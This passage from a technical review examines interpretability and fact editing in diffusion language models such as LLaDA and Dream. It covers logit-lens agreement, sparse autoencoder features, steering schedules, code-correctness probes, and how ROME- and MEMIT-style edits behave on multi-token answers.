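Agreement in MDLM and SEDD rises gradually with depth and time. In the large models, it jumps at about layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA.

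Part of the rise over time is copying, since the agreement figure includes filled positions as well as masked ones. In MDLM, the lens identified the visible token at more than 80% of filled positions from layer 5 onwards. At positions still masked, agreement in the last layer rose from 3.6% to 53.1% over the run, which is better evidence that the model's predictions approach the final text before the sampler fills those positions.

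The jump in the large models could mark the depth at which a prediction forms, or only the depth at which the output matrix can decode it. Decoding had a large effect in MDLM, which, unlike LLaDA, takes the noise level as an input and also uses it to adjust the final conversion into token scores. When the researchers left out that adjustment, the highest agreement fell from 87% to about 8%, even though the vectors were unchanged. Some causal evidence supports a late boundary in LLaDA, since the facts in Guo and colleagues' trace reached the answer position between layers 25 and 28.

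It is unclear from these four models whether size causes the contrast, because they also differ in depth and training, and the lens for the small models included the noise adjustment.

Dream's agreement at filled positions fell from 97.6% at step 32 to 66.4% at the last of 64 steps. Zhou and colleagues suspect that nearly complete text is unfamiliar input for the model. Whatever the cause, the drop need not affect the generated text, because the sampler doesn't use the outputs at filled positions.

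### Separate dictionaries for masks and words

*DLM-Scope* (February 2026) trained SAEs on the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for comparison. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, and the researchers covered six layers of each model. For the diffusion models, they trained separate SAEs on vectors at masked and visible positions. Separating them is a sensible precaution, because a single SAE might use many of its features to tell masks from words.

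Zhou and colleagues instead trained one SAE per layer over the full range of mask fractions. In MDLM, they checked whether the 20 features that best separated two classes of text did so equally well at all mask fractions. The separation typically varied by 14% to 22% around its mean. In a larger set of 50 features per layer, nearly three quarters of the topic features grew weaker as masking increased. Features from an SAE trained this way are therefore usable throughout a trajectory, but steering with the same strength may have more effect at some steps than at others.

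*DLM-Scope* tested the reconstructions causally by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and measuring the change in the model's loss. This replacement normally raises the loss because the reconstruction leaves something out. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, it lowered the loss when the SAE used few features. This effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models. In deep layers, an SAE that used too few features raised the loss more.

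A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, not lower it. In LLaDA, the change in loss shrank towards zero as the SAE used more features. The sparse reconstruction must be discarding something in the early layers that makes masked tokens harder to predict, but it isn't known what. Adding the discarded remainder $x - \hat{x}$ back piece by piece would be one way to find out.

The other measure of fidelity, explained variance, needs care in LLaDA:

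$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

A single channel with very large activations can dominate this ratio, as it can cosine similarity, so LLaDA's channel 3848 could produce high scores in the early layers even if the SAE failed to capture much of the activity in the other channels.

To test whether people can understand the features, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the passages that activated it most, then predict from that description which other passages would activate it. Its predictions were correct for 93% of passages for a feature about the Internet of Things and 29% for a feature described as responding to the letter "e".

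Training new SAEs for every tuned version of a model would take a lot of compute, so they also inserted SAEs from base Dream into instruction-tuned Dream. At layers 1 to 23, these changed the loss about as much as SAEs trained on the tuned model itself. At layer 27 they raised it considerably more, especially on the model's own responses to instructions. The early and middle SAEs evidently still fit after tuning, but the loss doesn't show whether each feature keeps its meaning or steers the tuned model in the same way.

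### Steering Dream and Qwen with the same method

To test steering, *DLM-Scope* compares 30-token continuations of neutral openings such as "Once upon a time". Dream generated them in 30 denoising steps, with the feature's direction added at every position in every step. The overall score is $C + 0.3P$, where $C$ is the rescaled increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity. A negative $P$ means the text became less fluent by this measure.

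| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, SAE from visible positions | Dream, SAE from masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream scores higher than Qwen at five of the six layers. The paper describes the advantage in deep layers as typically 2 to 10 times, but for this pair it is at most 1.6 times at layer 23. At layer 27, a ratio is meaningless because Qwen's score is negative.

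Layer 27 is the last layer, so a direction added there affects the token scores almost directly. Steering at this layer is close to manually raising the probability of certain words, and it reveals little about how the model represents a concept. The two models also have different SAEs, so the features being compared aren't the same. The researchers used the same range of strengths for both models, but the same $\alpha$ doesn't amount to the same intervention, because in Dream the direction is added at every position 30 times.

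Still, the method carries over in practice, since steering with a feature's direction changes Dream's text in the expected way. A direction taken from a single pass over the prompt alone, rather than from the denoising process, can also steer the text throughout denoising.

### Why repeated steering compounds

No vectors carry over between steps, so the effects of 30 additions can accumulate only in the text. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a positive word at any masked position are 1 to 4, steering triples these odds, and each positive word already visible doubles them. These assumptions give the following probabilities.

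| Positive words already visible | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The probability of another positive word doubles even though the steering strength stays constant. After three positive words, the visible text multiplies the odds by eight, while steering multiplies them by only three. If the researcher switched steering off at that point, the next word would still have a two-thirds probability of being positive.

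The effects of steering can compound in both autoregressive and diffusion models, because each conditions on text it has already generated under steering. In a diffusion model, a committed word influences unfilled positions on both sides of it. Steering can also raise the model's confidence in on-target words, so the sampler commits them earlier, while most of the text is still unfilled. A word that spoils the sentence affects the rest of the text in the same way, because it normally stays visible to the model until generation ends.

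Measured strength across a whole run is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the direction acts in one pass. Running the steered text through the model with steering switched off would separate the direction's effect from that of the already steered text, as described above for repeated patches, but neither *DLM-Scope* nor *Steering Without Breaking* includes that comparison. In the experiments of Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, guidance could usually stop while many positions were still masked, which is indirect evidence that much of the effect comes from the text.

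### When topic, sentiment and style form

If the words already visible strongly influence whether the rest of the text expresses an attribute, steering should have the most effect while the model is choosing the words that establish it. To find those steps, Zhou and colleagues generated 5,000 texts with each model, kept the ones that clearly expressed the attribute, and tracked the attribute's 20 most discriminating SAE features at every step.

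In MDLM's deepest tracked layer, topic features completed half of their rise within the first 2% of the run, while sentiment features took 23% of the run to do so. In LLaDA, sentiment rose faster early on, with about 72% of its rise in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all three attributes appeared only in the last quarter of the run.

The researchers attribute Dream's delay to its autoregressive origin, but the sampler may be a simpler explanation. They ran Dream for 256 steps on 64 positions. If the sampler spreads the remaining masks evenly over the remaining steps and rounds down to whole tokens, it fills nothing until 64 steps are left, which is 75% of the way through. Until then every pass would receive the same input, so no feature could grow. Counting the filled positions at each step would test this. If this explanation is right,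 steering during the first 192 steps has no effect on Dream's text, whatever the schedule.

### A schedule that follows the features

Zhou and colleagues divide the run into blocks and set the steering strength in each block $b$ to

$$\alpha_b = \alpha\,\frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

where $f_b$ is the share of the features' total growth that falls in that block. For topic in MDLM, 71% of the growth falls in the first of eight blocks, so steering has full strength there and at most $0.29/0.71 = 0.41$ of it in any later block.

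Varying the steering strength $\alpha_t$ across steps can shift an attribute more than uniform steering does, with the same disturbance to the model's predictions. Let $s_t$ be how much a unit of steering at step $t$ shifts the attribute in the finished text, and let $c_t$ measure how much it disturbs the predictions. The total shift is $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, and the total disturbance is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t c_t\alpha_t^2$. For a fixed total disturbance, the shift is largest when $\alpha_t \propto s_t/c_t$. For example, suppose there are four steps, with $c_t = 1$ at each step and $s_t$ equal to 3, 1, 0 and 0. Uniform steering at strength 1 gives a shift of 4 with a total disturbance of 2, while the best schedule gives a shift of 6.3 with the same disturbance.

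Neither quantity is known in practice, so the schedule uses feature growth as a stand-in. This is reasonable for LLaDA and Dream, where a feature can grow between steps only if the sampler has committed tokens in the meantime. Steering in one block at a time and measuring the finished text would estimate $s_t$ more directly. The sum also treats the steps as independent, which holds only for weak steering. Once committed words reinforce each other, the value of steering at step 40 depends on what happened at step 5.

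The next table compares the two schedules when the researchers steered one attribute at a time. Confidence is a classifier's average probability for the target attribute, and a language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | Confidence, uniform | Confidence, scheduled | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, uniform | Fluency, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
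| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

The clearest success is MDLM, where perplexity falls from 86.3 to 59.7, compared with 46.0 without steering, and control is almost unchanged. In SEDD and LLaDA, the text improves but control drops by about nine or ten points. Gentler steering would also have improved the text, so these rows alone don't show that the schedule is better.

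A comparison at equal strength has the same problem, because the schedule never exceeds the uniform strength and usually stays below it. When the researchers matched results by confidence instead, the schedule gave better text in 82.2% of cases, which supports the claim that it does less damage for the same control. The evidence doesn't show that it gives more control for the same damage, since it gave higher confidence in only 46.7% of cases when they matched results by text quality. This may be because both schedules often reach nearly full confidence, which leaves little room for a difference.

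Plain directions without an SAE are also worth testing further. In Dream, the difference between class averages reached 95.5% confidence with a fluency of 2.96, compared with 98.8% and 2.21 for scheduled SAE steering. In LLaDA it reached only 52.8%, but fluency hardly fell, and the best setting for all three attributes was 19, close to the tested maximum of 20. The researchers had also scaled this direction to length 1, whereas the SAE shifts kept their natural size. Higher settings might have shown that the plain direction works in LLaDA too.

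Perplexity is a poor measure of fluency in LLaDA because strong steering often produces repetitive text that is easy for a language model to predict. This also matters for *DLM-Scope*, because its overall score rewards lower perplexity. In the other three models, perplexity and the fluency ratings mostly agreed.

### Readable correctness that doesn't repair code

The best layers for steering an attribute can differ from the layer where it is easiest to read. In MDLM, a linear probe for sentiment was most accurate at layer 8, but steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 62 for layers 8 to 10. In SEDD, steering layers 8 to 10 had the larger effect, at 91 points compared with 39 for layers 5 to 7.

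The gap between reading and steering is wider for program correctness. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models that write code. They subtracted the average vector of programs that failed their tests from the average vector of programs that passed, and scored new programs by how far their vectors lay along this direction. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so differences in difficulty couldn't explain the result. At each model's best layer, a passing program outscored a failing one about 68% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

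Failing programs might just look different, so the researchers also made tiny edits such as changing `<` to `<=`. On these, the score still picked the passing version 67% to 69% of the time in DiffuCoder-7B, one of the six models. This is good evidence that the signal is related to correctness rather than style. But the score adds little to the information in the model's own token probabilities. On 19 problems, it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a measure based on the model's uncertainty. The researchers also chose the best layer on the same data, which slightly favours the probe.

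They then added the direction to DiffuCoder at every denoising step. The first experiment compared it with ten random directions of the same size.

| Intervention | Share of programs passing |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random directions, on average | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

In a second set of 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards passing and 5 when steered towards failing. It solved 15 when steered towards passing only at positions that were still masked. With so few tasks, a small gain from steering towards passing could go unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

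Pushing towards failure did more harm than pushing in random directions, so the direction does have an effect. Some of the harm came from programs failing to compile, as only 16 compiled instead of 26. But among those that compiled, the share that passed also fell, from 58% to 31%.

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict on a program is too coarse to repair it, since one failure needs a different boundary condition and another a different algorithm. The timing of the steering could also be part of the problem. They describe the DiffuCoder vectors in their analysis as averages over the response at the last denoising step, when the program is essentially written, but they steered from the first step, when the response was all masks. A direction that separates finished programs may not be meaningful at a masked position. Fitting a separate direction at each stage of denoising,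 and steering with it only at that stage, would test this.

The researchers also optimised a direction to make the tokens of known correct solutions more probable. Adding it at every position cut the number of solved tasks from 15 to 5, and only 9 programs compiled. They had trained it on a fully masked response but applied it at all 32 steps, while the visible code kept changing.

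## Do edits work where tracing says they should?

Model editing usually changes a model's stored weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer, whereas steering works only while the researcher keeps adding a direction to the activations. Locate-then-edit methods use causal tracing to choose which weights to change. In autoregressive models, a successful edit is weak evidence that the trace was right, and the evidence is no stronger in diffusion models. Edits near the traced site work in LLaDA and Dream, but they often fail when the new answer has several tokens or when a question reverses subject and object.

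### An MLP matrix as a store of facts

An MLP layer ends with a matrix $W$ that turns a vector of activations $k$ into the layer's output $v$:

$$Wk = v$$

ROME and its successor MEMIT treat $W$ as a memory, in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value stored under it. In "Lionel Messi plays for", the key at "Messi" identifies the player, and the value adds what the model has learned about him to the residual stream. To change the answer from "FC Barcelona" to "Inter Miami", the editor works in two stages:

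1. It keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the new answer probable when inserted at the last subject token.
2. It changes $W$ so that the key $k$ now produces $v^*$, while other keys produce nearly the same output as before.

ROME carries out the second stage in one layer:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

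Here $C$ describes how keys vary over ordinary text. Since $\hat{k}^\top k = 1$, the new matrix maps $k$ exactly to $v^*$. For any other key $q$, $\hat{k}^\top q$ gives the share of the change that takes effect, which Guo and colleagues call the trigger strength. If a paraphrase produces a key with a trigger strength of 0.6, the layer's output changes by 60% of the intended amount.

MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. In each layer it adds

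$$\Delta = RK^\top(C + KK^\top)^{-1}$$

to $W$, where the columns of $K$ are the facts' keys and the columns of $R$ are the required changes in output. In this formula, $C$ also includes a weight that sets how strongly the update protects existing associations.

### Why a successful edit doesn't confirm a trace

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, traced each one through the MLPs, and edited it with ROME at nine layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

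ROME succeeded almost completely at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no connection between tracing and edit success with other editing methods and measures. Tracing predicted success somewhat when they made the editing task more like tracing, by training the edit to restore the true answer from a noisy subject. Even then, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing result.

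One explanation is that tracing tests which activations carry the original fact, while an edit adds a strong new signal that later layers may pass on regardless of where that fact was stored. A successful edit at the traced site therefore shows that the weights there can control the answer, but not that the model stored the fact there, that the same edit would fail elsewhere, or that a stronger trace means a better edit.

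### Where edits work best in LLaDA and Dream

Park and Jo kept MEMIT's algorithm and changed only its inputs. They placed one mask after the prompt for each token of the new answer and optimised $v^*$ to make each token probable at its mask. They also computed the key from this masked input, because the masks can affect the vector at "Messi". They then edited 500 CounterFact facts in one batch and counted an edit as successful if the generated text contained the new answer.

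In both LLaDA and Dream, edits worked best at the last subject token. They were still fairly successful at the first subject token, but much less so after the subject. In LLaDA-1.5, for example, success was 68% at the first subject token, 95% at the last and 41% at the word after it.

Guo and colleagues also got the best results at the last subject token when they used ROME in layer 7 of LLaDA, but the position mattered less. On the original prompt, 97.5% to 98.2% of edits succeeded whether they used the first token, the last or an average over the subject. Their measure is more lenient, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. The difference was larger on paraphrases, where 67.6% of edits succeeded with the first token and 82.1% with the last.

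In DiffuGPT, tracing clearly did not identify the best place to edit. The trace peaked at the first subject token, where 62% of edits succeeded, compared with 91% at the last subject token.

The agreement between tracing and editing across layers also varies by model. When Park and Jo moved a window of four layers through each network, the best window was layers 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. Across windows, tracing effect and edit success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers after the tracing effect had faded.

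Even LLaDA's 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it comes from comparing two averages over many facts, while they compared the trace and the edit for each fact. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so their data can't show whether a particular fact's trace predicts where to edit it.

Most edits also worked under different decoding settings. With the response length matched to the answer, 91% of edits succeeded in LLaDA and 97% in Dream. With responses of 8, 16 or 32 tokens and the same number of denoising steps, success was 82% to 86% in LLaDA and 93% to 95% in Dream. The editor had computed nearly all of these edits with a single mask, so extra masks evidently don't change the key enough to disable most edits. A longer response also gives the new answer more places to appear, which may hide some of the drop in success.

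### Editing "Inter Miami" into a diffusion model

About 98% of the answers in CounterFact are a single token for LLaDA. To study longer answers, Park and Jo used KAMEL, a dataset whose answers vary more in length, and edited 200 facts at each length from one to four tokens. From one token to four, the success rate fell from 98% to 89% in LLaMA-3 and from 100% to 95% in Qwen2.5. It fell from 92% to 27% in LLaDA and from 97% to 34% in Dream.

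Suppose that "Inter" and "Miami" are one token each. The editor optimises $v^*$ on the input "Lionel Messi plays for □ □", so that the model predicts "Inter" at the first mask and "Miami" at the second. During generation, the sampler commits "Inter" first, and the next input is "Lionel Messi plays for Inter □". The editor never optimised for this input, and it differs from the original in two ways that matter:

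- The vector at "Messi" can now take in "Inter" through attention, so its key may no longer match the one that the editor used.
- The visible word "Inter" is itself evidence about the next token. If the model has often seen "Inter Milan" in training, that evidence may outweigh the edit.

After the sampler commits "Inter", the model has to fill "Inter □", an input that the editor never used. It could then write "Inter Milan", although it predicted both words of "Inter Miami" correctly one step earlier. If the sampler commits "Miami" first, the model has to fill "□ Miami", which the editor never used either. A four-token answer has 14 such partly filled states. An autoregressive model avoids this mismatch because its editor optimises "Miami" with "Inter" visible, matching the order in which the model writes them.

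To test this explanation, Park and Jo selected edits for which LLaDA predicted every answer token correctly when the whole answer was masked. When they then revealed the first correct token, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 33% of two-token answers, 35% of three-token answers and 53% of four-token answers. Real generation failed in a similar way, since 60% to 74% of failed answers still had at least one correct token in the right place. For example, an edit towards "trance", which LLaDA splits into "tr" and "ance", could produce "dance" or "trit".

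But partly filled answers can't explain most of the decline. When the sampler filled all three masks of a three-token answer in a single step, leaving no partly filled state, only 40% of edits succeeded in LLaDA, compared with 33% when it filled one position at a time. For four-token answers, the figures were 31% and 27%. Most of the drop from 92% therefore occurs in the fully masked state, the only state the editor optimised for. Perhaps a single value can't easily produce several different tokens at once, or the editor needs more optimisation steps to find one that does.

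### Optimising over partly filled answers

Park and Jo's correction changes only how the editor finds $v^*$. The first optimisation step masks every answer token. Each later step reveals a random number of correct tokens, from none to all but one, at random positions, and the editor optimises the predictions at the remaining masks. For "Inter Miami", it now optimises with the answer shown as "□ □", "Inter □" and "□ Miami". The table shows the percentage of successful edits for these models and their autoregressive partners.

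| Answer length | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 95 | 60 | 87 | 99 | 88 | 99 |
| 3 tokens | 92 | 33 | 76 | 97 | 47 | 90 |
| 4 tokens | 89 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 34 | 80 |

In LLaDA, the corrected editor also ran four times as many optimisation steps as the uncorrected one. When the uncorrected editor ran the same number of steps, its success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 39%. The extra steps therefore account for 12 points of the improvement, and the partly filled answers account for the other 34.

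Revealing tokens at random positions worked better than always revealing them from left to right (76% against 59% for three-token answers in LLaDA). The corrected editor's success rate varied little with the sampler, ranging from 70% to 75% on four-token answers across five rules for choosing the next position, including random order.

The correction also helped when the sampler filled the whole answer at once, raising success from 40% to 78% for three-token answers and from 31% to 72% for four-token answers, so it must improve the prediction from a fully masked answer as well as the later ones. Training on easier, partly filled versions may help the editor find a value that supports the whole answer. The correction works, but its success is weaker evidence for Park and Jo's diagnosis than it first appears.

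The same correction helped AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts the update to directions that preserve existing knowledge. In LLaDA, it raised AlphaEdit's success on four-token answers from 34% to 91%. MEMIT edits, with or without the correction, kept LLaDA's average over six general-ability benchmarks within half a percentage point of the unedited model's.

For four-token answers, even the corrected edit carried over to a reworded question only 36% of the time in LLaDA and 60% in Dream.

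### Other wordings and the reverse question

Guo and colleagues attribute failures on paraphrases to the key. In their account of recall, the vector at the subject includes the question's wording, so a reworded question produces a different key and activates the edit only weakly. They therefore compute each edit from many masked versions of one statement, which they call views. For an invented edit that moves Malaysia's capital to Jakarta, the views would look like this:

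| Kind of view | Input | Answer to optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The capital of Malaysia is □ | "Jakarta" |
| Relation partly masked | The □ of Malaysia is □ | "Jakarta" at the final mask |
| Added context | According to records, the capital of Malaysia is □, as documented | "Jakarta" |
| Reverse | The capital of □ is Jakarta | "Malaysia" |

The editor averages the keys from all the forward views and looks for one value that produces "Jakarta" in each. Hiding parts of the relation makes the edit less dependent on the relation's exact wording, without the need to write paraphrases. The reverse views give a second pair, with the key at "Jakarta" and a value that produces "Malaysia". ROME then writes both pairs into the same MLP layer.

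Guo and colleagues tested reverse questions with the BAKE benchmark. In this example, the model would have to prefer "Malaysia" to "Indonesia" when asked which country has Jakarta as its capital. The table shows how often each model made the required choice.

| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation always visible | 42.0% | 73.0% |
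| Both directions, relation sometimes masked | 63.2% | 83.6% |

A forward edit alone had no effect on reverse questions, even though both models can use context on either side of a mask. The editor has to store the reverse association separately. The extra gain from masking the relation doesn't come from using more views, because LLaDA still scored 63.8% when the editor used the same number of views as in the third row.

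These results support the need for a second key but provide little evidence about whether the key depends on the question's wording. A forward edit changes the output for the key at "Malaysia", while a reverse question produces a key at "Jakarta", so the edit would fail to carry over even if each key represented only the country or city.

Paraphrases are a better test, and the evidence from them is less favourable to Guo and colleagues' account. In LLaDA, the forward edit had a trigger strength of 0.61 on paraphrases. The full set of views raised this only to 0.62, but it more than doubled the new answer's average advantage over the old one, from 1.5 to 3.3 nats. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better value rather than a key that matched more wordings. In their own analysis, the researchers also attribute the gain mainly to the value.

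Masking the relation could also make an edit too broad. In the view "The □ of Malaysia is □", the hidden word might be "capital", "currency" or "king", but the editor still optimises for "Jakarta". The edited model might then answer "Jakarta" to other questions about Malaysia. Guo and colleagues checked the same relation for similar subjects, as well as unrelated text, and found no added damage in LLaDA from masking the relation. Neither check covers other questions about the edited subject.

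Free-form answers improved less than the forced choices. On QAEdit benchmark questions that the models had got completely wrong, the edits made 17.6% of LLaDA's answers and 23.8% of Dream's fully correct. On paraphrased questions, the figures were 12.6% and 20.2%. When Guo and colleagues added Park and Jo's partly filled answers to the views, LLaDA's figures rose to 35.0% on the original questions and 26.7% on the paraphrases. The two changes thus complement each other, since the views cover different questions and the partly filled answers cover different stages of writing the answer.

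### An edit applied at every denoising step

The editor in *TimeROME-DLM* is meant to suppress facts rather than replace them, and it leaves the weights unchanged. For each fact, it stores a vector for the subject and a shift from the original answer towards "I don't know." At every token position and every denoising step, it compares the residual stream at layer 19 with the stored subject vectors and adds the shifts for those that match.

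Yao and colleagues tested the edit on 40 facts about invented authors from TOFU. It lowered the log-probability of the original answers by about 83 nats when it acted at every step, but by only 32 nats when it acted only at step 2. An edit limited to step 2 misses any answer committed at another step.

The Temporal Indirect Effect pointed to steps 1 and 2, but the final edit acts at every step regardless of the trace, so its success can't confirm that facts are located at particular steps. The result of editing at step 2 alone is slightly more informative. If all eight steps contributed equally and their effects added up, step 2 would account for about 10 nats, not 32. But the effects may overlap, in which case an edit at step 5 alone might also achieve 32.

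It is also unclear what "step 2" means in this score. The researchers seem to estimate the log-probabilities from 16 random maskings of the text, as is common for masked diffusion models, and a random masking doesn't belong to any particular step of a run.

The evidence for the chosen layer is also incomplete. Yao and colleagues write that editing a random layer causes too much forgetting, but in their main results, a random-layer edit barely changes the answers' log-probability (−35.55, compared with −35.70 without an edit).

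Much of the suppression also affected facts the model was supposed to keep. The next table shows how far the log-probability of correct answers fell, in nats, for the 40 target facts and for other TOFU facts.

| Method | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| *TimeROME-DLM*, strongest setting | 83.2 | 54.3 |
| *TimeROME-DLM*, moderate setting | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 11.9 | 5.1 |
| MEMIT | 3.3 | 0.6 |

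At the moderate setting, the edit suppressed the target facts only slightly more than the facts it was meant to preserve. So a large drop on the target facts is poor evidence that the edit acts where the model stores them. The edit may instead make many answers about authors less probable.

### Why the two teams disagree about MEMIT

Yao and colleagues argue that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail in diffusion models because the site at the subject token no longer exists. They report that these methods either do catastrophic damage to facts they should preserve or leave the model unchanged. But Park and Jo successfully edited single-token answers with MEMIT at that site. The results in the table above also conflict with Yao and colleagues' account, since neither MEMIT nor AlphaEdit caused a collapse there, and AlphaEdit had a larger effect on the target facts than *TimeROME-DLM* at its moderate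 setting.

The implementations may differ in ways that affect the results. Park and Jo added masks to every input from which MEMIT computes its keys and values, and they chose the layers by testing edits directly. The best layers were 4 to 7 in LLaDA and 1 to 4 in LLaMA-3. Yao and colleagues describe their versions only as autoregressive recipes adapted to the diffusion model's forward pass, and say they placed the edits at the autoregressive location. If they computed the keys without masks or used unsuitable layers, their edits would be weaker even if the subject-token site exists.

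The tasks also differ. Park and Jo got their best results when replacing one short answer with another. If the TOFU experiment used MEMIT to make the model answer "I don't know.", the target was several tokens long, and the uncorrected version of MEMIT usually fails on such targets.

The measures aren't comparable either. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.80 to 0.04, and the model now writes something else. Park and Jo would count this as a success if the new text contained the intended answer, but the old answer's log-probability would have fallen by only 3 nats. A 3.3-nat drop could therefore reflect a successful edit, or almost no visible change if it were spread over a long answer that was already improbable. Similarly, much of an 83-nat drop may occur after the model has stopped producing the answer.

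Park and Jo's experiments are better evidence than *TimeROME-DLM* on whether locate-then-edit can transfer, because they compared token positions directly and it did not. Guo and colleagues also independently got ROME to work at the last subject token in both LLaDA and Dream. The poor result from one adaptation of MEMIT doesn't outweigh these successes, but it leaves open whether a well-adapted MEMIT can suppress long answers such as those in TOFU. Researchers could test this by running Park and Jo's corrected editor on TOFU and checking whether the generated answers omit the facts to forget and retain the facts to keep.
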